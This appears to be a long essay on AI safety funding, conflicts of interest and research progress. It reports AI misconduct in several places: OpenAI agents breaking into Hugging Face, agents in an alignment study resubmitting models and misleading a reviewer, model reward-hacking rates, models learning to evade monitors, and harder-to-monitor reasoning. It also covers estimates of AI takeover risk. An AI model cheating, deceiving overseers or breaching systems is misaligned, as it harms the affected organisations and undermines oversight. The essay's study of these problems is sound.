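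Suppose a nonprofit needs $10 million a year and gets $6 million of it from people whose wealth is in AI shares. If the shares lose half their value and the donors cut their gifts in proportion, the nonprofit loses $3 million and may have to dismiss a third of its staff. A serious accident with an AI system could easily cause such a fall in prices, so the nonprofit might lose this money just when people needed its research most.

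The link also has an advantage. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, so donors will have more to give when the danger is greater and less time is left. A donor holding only government bonds would have no more money in that situation than in any other. The arrangement fails mainly when prices fall while the technology keeps improving, which can happen if investors decide that they paid too much.

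Donors can reduce the risk by giving cash well in advance. Epoch AI's grant lasts three years, so a bad month on the stock market doesn't affect its payroll. Many FTX Future Fund grantees lacked this protection.

### Conflicts of interest

Critics also object that funders of safety research have a stake in its conclusions. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) points out that the founders and investors who are speeding up AI are also spending billions to shape its effects on society. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic. So did Macroscopic Ventures, a smaller funder that gave about $30 million in 2025, according to EA Forum. Karnofsky, who married Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025.

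Moskovitz and Tuna have dealt with part of the problem. A spokesperson told the New York Times that they moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well. Even a donor who sincerely wants to do good with that money could be reluctant to pay for work that might ruin the company.

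After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face over several days in 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood depends heavily for funding on Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI is Anthropic's biggest rival. Nobody has shown that this affected the findings, and OpenAI itself chose the investigators. An equally thorough investigation of Anthropic, with the same funding, would be a harder test of Redwood's independence.

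The OpenAI Foundation has a closer connection still, because it controls the company whose shares it owns. If its board slows OpenAI down for safety, the foundation may lose billions of dollars. Defenders can reply that the board is one of the few bodies with the legal power to slow OpenAI down, and that its members should use this power whatever happens to the share price. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, thought that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as what the nonprofit does with its wealth. By that standard, a careful decision about one dangerous model could matter more than all of the foundation's grants.

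Public money is an alternative, since a government department doesn't own shares in the companies it tests, but governments have their own conflicts of interest. Britain wanted investment from AI companies, and its institute needs their cooperation to test models before release.

### One donor and a map of the money

Coefficient Giving's growth has left the field about as dependent on one donor as it was in 2022. Jaan Tallinn's main fund gave $34.33 million in its 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki. Coefficient Giving's $351 million is about 85% of the total for that fund, Macroscopic Ventures ($30 million) and itself. The total omits many smaller donors, but it includes some money that Tallinn's fund and Macroscopic gave to other subjects.

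Coefficient Giving says it wants other funders in the field. It has welcomed two groups that advise donors and run their own funds, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Berger has said that he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to dominate the coming wave of philanthropy. But new funds don't necessarily bring new donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a fund that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced in 2026. Its first money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Even with the same donors, a second fund is useful to a researcher whom the first has turned down, as long as different people make the decisions.

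Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, sees the concentration of funding as a political problem. She argues that a few rich effective altruists have paid for a network of organisations that makes fear of human extinction look more widespread than it is. She has mapped the funding and puts the total at $2.879 billion.

An earlier post of hers, saved in *Test Information Space*, shows how totals like this can grow. She took two summaries of public data, which gave $500 million and $883 million, and added the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. This raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. She was right that the summaries had left out the largest gift in the field, but she added the coins' paper value to sums that were mostly grants. Any of that money the institute passed on to organisations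 already on the list would also be counted twice.

A total for the whole network also combines very different activities. A complete list of Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk includes those to OpenAI and the Georgetown policy centre. Training programmes, campaigns and journalism belong on it too if the aim is to measure influence. The $2.879 billion therefore doesn't measure spending on making AI controllable.

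Supporters of safety work could answer Weiss-Blatt better by comparing what safety groups and AI companies each spend on lobbying and publicity. They sometimes point instead to the hundreds of billions that companies spend on AI, and her total is only about 0.4% of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026. But spending on data centres doesn't pay for letters to legislators or training for journalists, and a few million dollars can have a large effect on a small policy debate.

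## What the money has achieved, and whether earlier money would have helped

Donors gave this money to bring the control problem closer to a solution. A solution would be a method that keeps a system under control even when it is more capable than the people checking it and could get away with disobeying them. Those people would also need good evidence that the method works before they relied on it.

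Nobody has such a method. But researchers in late 2026 can measure many kinds of bad behaviour in working systems and reduce some of them, which almost nobody could do in 2014.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the evidence matters so much. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to align their more capable successors. An agent might sabotage the work, or the agents and human researchers might find no solution and know that they had failed. The paper focuses more on a third possibility, that the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then build the next system, wrongly believing that it was safe.

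### Ten failures with a score

AI agents can already do some of the work of fixing alignment failures when the failures are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, reward hacking, power-seeking, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

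For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
2. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects it if it uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers.
3. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
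4. Send the model to a separate evaluator and share the score with the other agents.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one of two tests and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If it closed none of the gap on the second test, it would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one test.

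On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they did not remove the failures. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts.

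Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours from all 28 researchers would cost $33,600. For failures that someone can score, a shortage of researchers may soon matter much less than it did.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of this cheating produced a method that the study reported, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

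In one experiment that came closer to the control problem itself, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released, which had far more training, scored 72%.

This is encouraging, but the two models were close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index, so the result is only weak evidence about a system far more capable than its supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, on an earlier study, acknowledges that discussion of how to supervise smarter-than-human models has been mostly theoretical. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The approach needs a test to improve on, and nobody can write a test for a failure they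 haven't noticed.

### Choosing what to work on

Much of the research on control has no score to measure progress, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this. A model wrote research proposals on AI safety, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the ratings differed by at least two points.

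The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60% of about 92 pairs, where chance would give 50%. They estimated that another human researcher would do so in 77%. With so few pairs, each model's result could easily be off by ten percentage points, and almost all the models did about as well as chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on a separate set of pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so the gap between models and human researchers may close fairly soon.

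The human researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had excluded the less confident ratings, and reached 77% only among the clearest cases. Proposals written by one model in answer to the same question may be harder to tell apart than real grant applications. Even so, a foundation that lets one or two people approve large grants quickly should expect other experts to disagree with many of its choices. Even when experts agree, they could all be wrong about which research will help.

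### Looking inside the models

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is one of the clearer examples of what money has bought. If researchers could read a model's plans directly, they wouldn't have to rely on its behaviour during tests.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, donors and companies put tens of millions of dollars into mechanistic interpretability after researchers found in 2023 that combinations of neurons in a very small model stood for recognisable concepts. By 2025 much of the excitement had gone. Different teams produced different maps of the concepts in the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to text unrelated to religion. Lie detectors built from the maps generally did no better than simpler ones.

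*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team later made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

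Part of the reason is that an easier method of supervision is becoming less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which people can check for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on models' internal activity, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

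Some people are much more hopeful. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron signals in one language model had one main function. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought alignment could now become a "normal science". In *I Can See Everything*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the work solid but some of the claims about it overblown. This was partly because people were comparing the 90% with an older figure of 1.7% that measured something different. Even if Cammarata is right, someone who knows what each neuron does may still not know what billions of them will do together in a new situation.

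### How often models cheat

Reward hacking was a cleaning robot with its eyes closed when Amodei and colleagues wrote about it in 2016. Companies now have to deal with it in products. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the results of 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat at its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates for some of the leading models:

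| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The differences show that developers can greatly reduce cheating. Gray Swan still wants rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat in ordinary work, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If a company's agents had 1,000 chances to cheat each week, a rate of 0.8% would mean about eight acts of cheating, and a rate of 4.1% would mean about 41.

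The rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, at 11%, while the next best model cheated 39% of the time. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, warned that training may also teach models to avoid the monitors meant to catch them. A low rate could mean that a model is honest or that it hides its cheating well.

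This became harder to dismiss as an academic worry in 2026, when models from several companies got into outside computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: they reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. Weld and Etzioni had tried to prevent the second fault in 1994 with rules for programs that delete files.

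### From a coin toss to "very small"

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, began a public lecture in November 2026 by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He expects more caution than that and a lower risk, though still an exceptionally high one. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He says any such number is a subjective opinion.

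Christiano thinks the available remedies are promising but incomplete. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He expects training from human feedback to break down at some point, and his own institute is working on a theoretical alternative. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts its chance of success nearer 10% than 50%. If donors could find five unrelated approaches with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That is a good argument for funding several, although real approaches often fail for the same reasons.

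Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Cindy Davis quotes this remark in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, whose title comes from a goal in Anthropic's public benefit report.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI is somewhere in between. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak wants to extend present methods by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor and restrain others. But he expects this to fail on the current path, and making it work would require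 a limit on the pace of progress that he doesn't know how to set.

Even some people who want to extend present methods think the methods need more time. The evidence supports using these methods for behaviour that people can score. It doesn't yet show whether they will work when people can't judge the results, which is the part of the problem that worries Christiano most.

### What ten more years would have bought

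Money given in 2005 would mainly have trained people. A doctorate takes about five years, and most new graduates need several more before they can lead a team. Suppose a field starts with ten people who can supervise others, and their number doubles every five years. By 2025 it would have 40 of them if it started in 2015, but 160 if it started in 2005. The AI control field is short of such people now, and it probably turned some away when the 2015 competition drew about 300 applications for 37 grants.

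The field can also grow by taking in people trained for other work, which the example leaves out. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and began moving well over 100 employees from other work to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. That is more people than the highest estimate for the safety teams of four companies combined a few years earlier. Good engineers can evidently change subjects quickly if their employer wants them to. It is much harder to quickly produce someone like Christiano, whom one of the 2015 grants had supported.

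Earlier money would have done less for the experiments. The 2017 work on learning from human preferences needed programs that could learn Atari games from the images on the screen, and DeepMind first demonstrated one in 2013. A better-funded field might have done this work up to four years sooner, but the human comparisons were so cheap that money was hardly the main obstacle. The five small models in the study by Chen and colleagues all date from 2024 or later, so no grant in 2005 could have paid for experiments on them.

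Theoretical work could have been done earlier. If donors had given $10 million a year for the ten years to 2014, they could have supported 33 researchers at $300,000 a year each. The total, $100 million, is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 alone. At that price, a clearer account of the shutdown problem and a dozen people ready to lead teams when neural networks began to work might have been enough to justify the spending.

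MIRI's history is a reason for caution. It was one of only two substantial places to send the money, and it already had reserves it wasn't spending. In 2017 it began a new line of research alongside its earlier mathematics, and the next year it decided to keep most of its results private. At the end of 2020, its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the new research had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Soares and Yudkowsky now argue for an international ban on building superintelligence.

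If donors had given MIRI ten times as much, they would probably have paid for more work that MIRI later abandoned. They might also have learned sooner that the work wasn't succeeding, which would have had some value. Funding several competing groups would have been a better use of the money, but in 2012 donors would have had to create them.

More money could probably have helped most from 2013 to 2016. Neural networks had started to work and strong applicants were available, yet the field still spent only $6.56 million in 2016. Before 2013, extra money would have been a cheap gamble on theory and training. It might well have left the field better prepared, but it is hard to see how it would have solved the problem.

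### Did early concern speed AI up?

Some critics think the early warnings did more harm than good, because they encouraged people to build advanced AI. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual Summit in 2010, when few investors would consider a company aiming to build human-level AI. Thiel's fund became an early backer, and Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk invested too. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

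Musk, Sam Altman and their co-founders started OpenAI at the end of 2015, largely because they didn't want Google to control the technology. Altman had praised *Superintelligence* on his blog that year. In 2023 he wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, by helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

Safety research may also have contributed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that training from human feedback made it possible to release chatbots to the public and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. A method that makes systems do what people want usually makes them more useful, and so more profitable.

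Defenders can reply that the main advances came from elsewhere. Hinton's group in Toronto built the image-recognition network that convinced much of the field in 2012, and researchers at Google designed the type of network behind modern chatbots. Neither depended on anyone's fear of superintelligence. If DeepMind had never found its first investors, Google would still have had the computers, data and money to pursue AI. Some people who joined these companies because they were worried also later built safety teams there.

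Anthropic makes a newer version of this defence. Amodei argues that a company with good practices at the front of the field puts pressure on its rivals to copy them, because job candidates and customers ask for the same things. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic also pressures its rivals to build superintelligence faster. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange about the company's record. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, pointed to its deals for $500 billion of computing and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. In the company's defence, Amodei pointed to costly decisions such as delaying the release of a powerful model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

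Even if early concern brought advanced AI forward by only one year, the field would lose a year of research at the end, when it has the most money and the best systems to study. At the 2026 rate, one foundation would commit over $1 billion in that year. The loss would be greater if AI research speeds up the way mathematics did in 2026, a possibility Christiano raised in his second lecture, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

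The charge is fairly convincing about OpenAI, since its founders said they started it partly because leaving AI to Google was dangerous. It is less convincing about DeepMind, which its founders wanted to build anyway, though they might have struggled to pay for it. Nobody knows by how many months either company sped up AI. But the charge is mostly about investments in AI companies, and it doesn't give donors much reason to regret paying theorists, since MIRI's proofs about ideal agents almost certainly didn't help anyone build a chatbot.

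### Jones's price for a safer future

The economist Charles Jones approached the question of money from the other end. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked what it would be worth to avoid the danger. American officials value a life at around $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. For a 1% risk of death, this gives:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

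That is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, it could justify spending $5,000 per person each year, or about 5% of GDP. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones's full model also considers how much each extra dollar achieves. In a simplified form, let δ(x) be the risk that remains when a country spends x dollars per person, and V the value of a life. The country should keep spending until:

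−δ′(x) × V = 1

The left side is what the next dollar buys. When V is $10 million, the country should stop increasing its spending once another dollar per person would lower the risk by only one in ten million, because that reduction is worth one dollar.

Jones's estimate of how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI depends mainly on the size of the risk, the value of a life, the effectiveness of the spending, and how much people care about future generations. Klement reports several of the results in *Preventing the terminator scenario*. In one case, the United States should spend about four times its defence budget. Halving the assumed risk lowers the figure to 8.3% of GDP. If spending could remove only 20% of the risk instead of half, the figure is 5.9%, and if people also value the lives of later generations, it is 29.5%. Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified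 in most of the cases he considered, even for people who care only about those already alive.

Not all of this would go to the control problem, because Jones also includes the risk of people using AI to kill, for example with an engineered virus (Gilson, 2026).

The weakest assumption is about what the money can achieve. Suppose the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. The answer then depends on how much it costs to halve the part that is avoidable:

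| Cost per person of each halving | Best total spending per person |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | about $5,100 |
| $10,000 | about $17,900 |
| $40,000 | nothing |

In the last row, even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. These costs are invented, but nobody has real figures to replace them. Chen and colleagues measured how much of a gap their agents closed on a test of deception, but they can't say how far that lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In a passage quoted by DT Next, Jones wrote that the question had first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

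His model also doesn't account for whether anyone is ready to use the money. One per cent of American GDP in 2014 was about $175 billion, or 100,000 times what the field spent that year. MIRI and FHI could not have spent even a thousandth of it on hiring.

The same arithmetic justifies smaller sums almost too easily. There were about 320 million Americans in 2014, so at $10 million a life, a $10 million research programme would have paid for itself by lowering each American's risk of death by about three in a billion. A few dozen good researchers could plausibly have managed that, but nobody could have measured it, and a donor could have made the same claim for almost any project connected with human survival. Karnofsky had refused to give on that basis in 2012.
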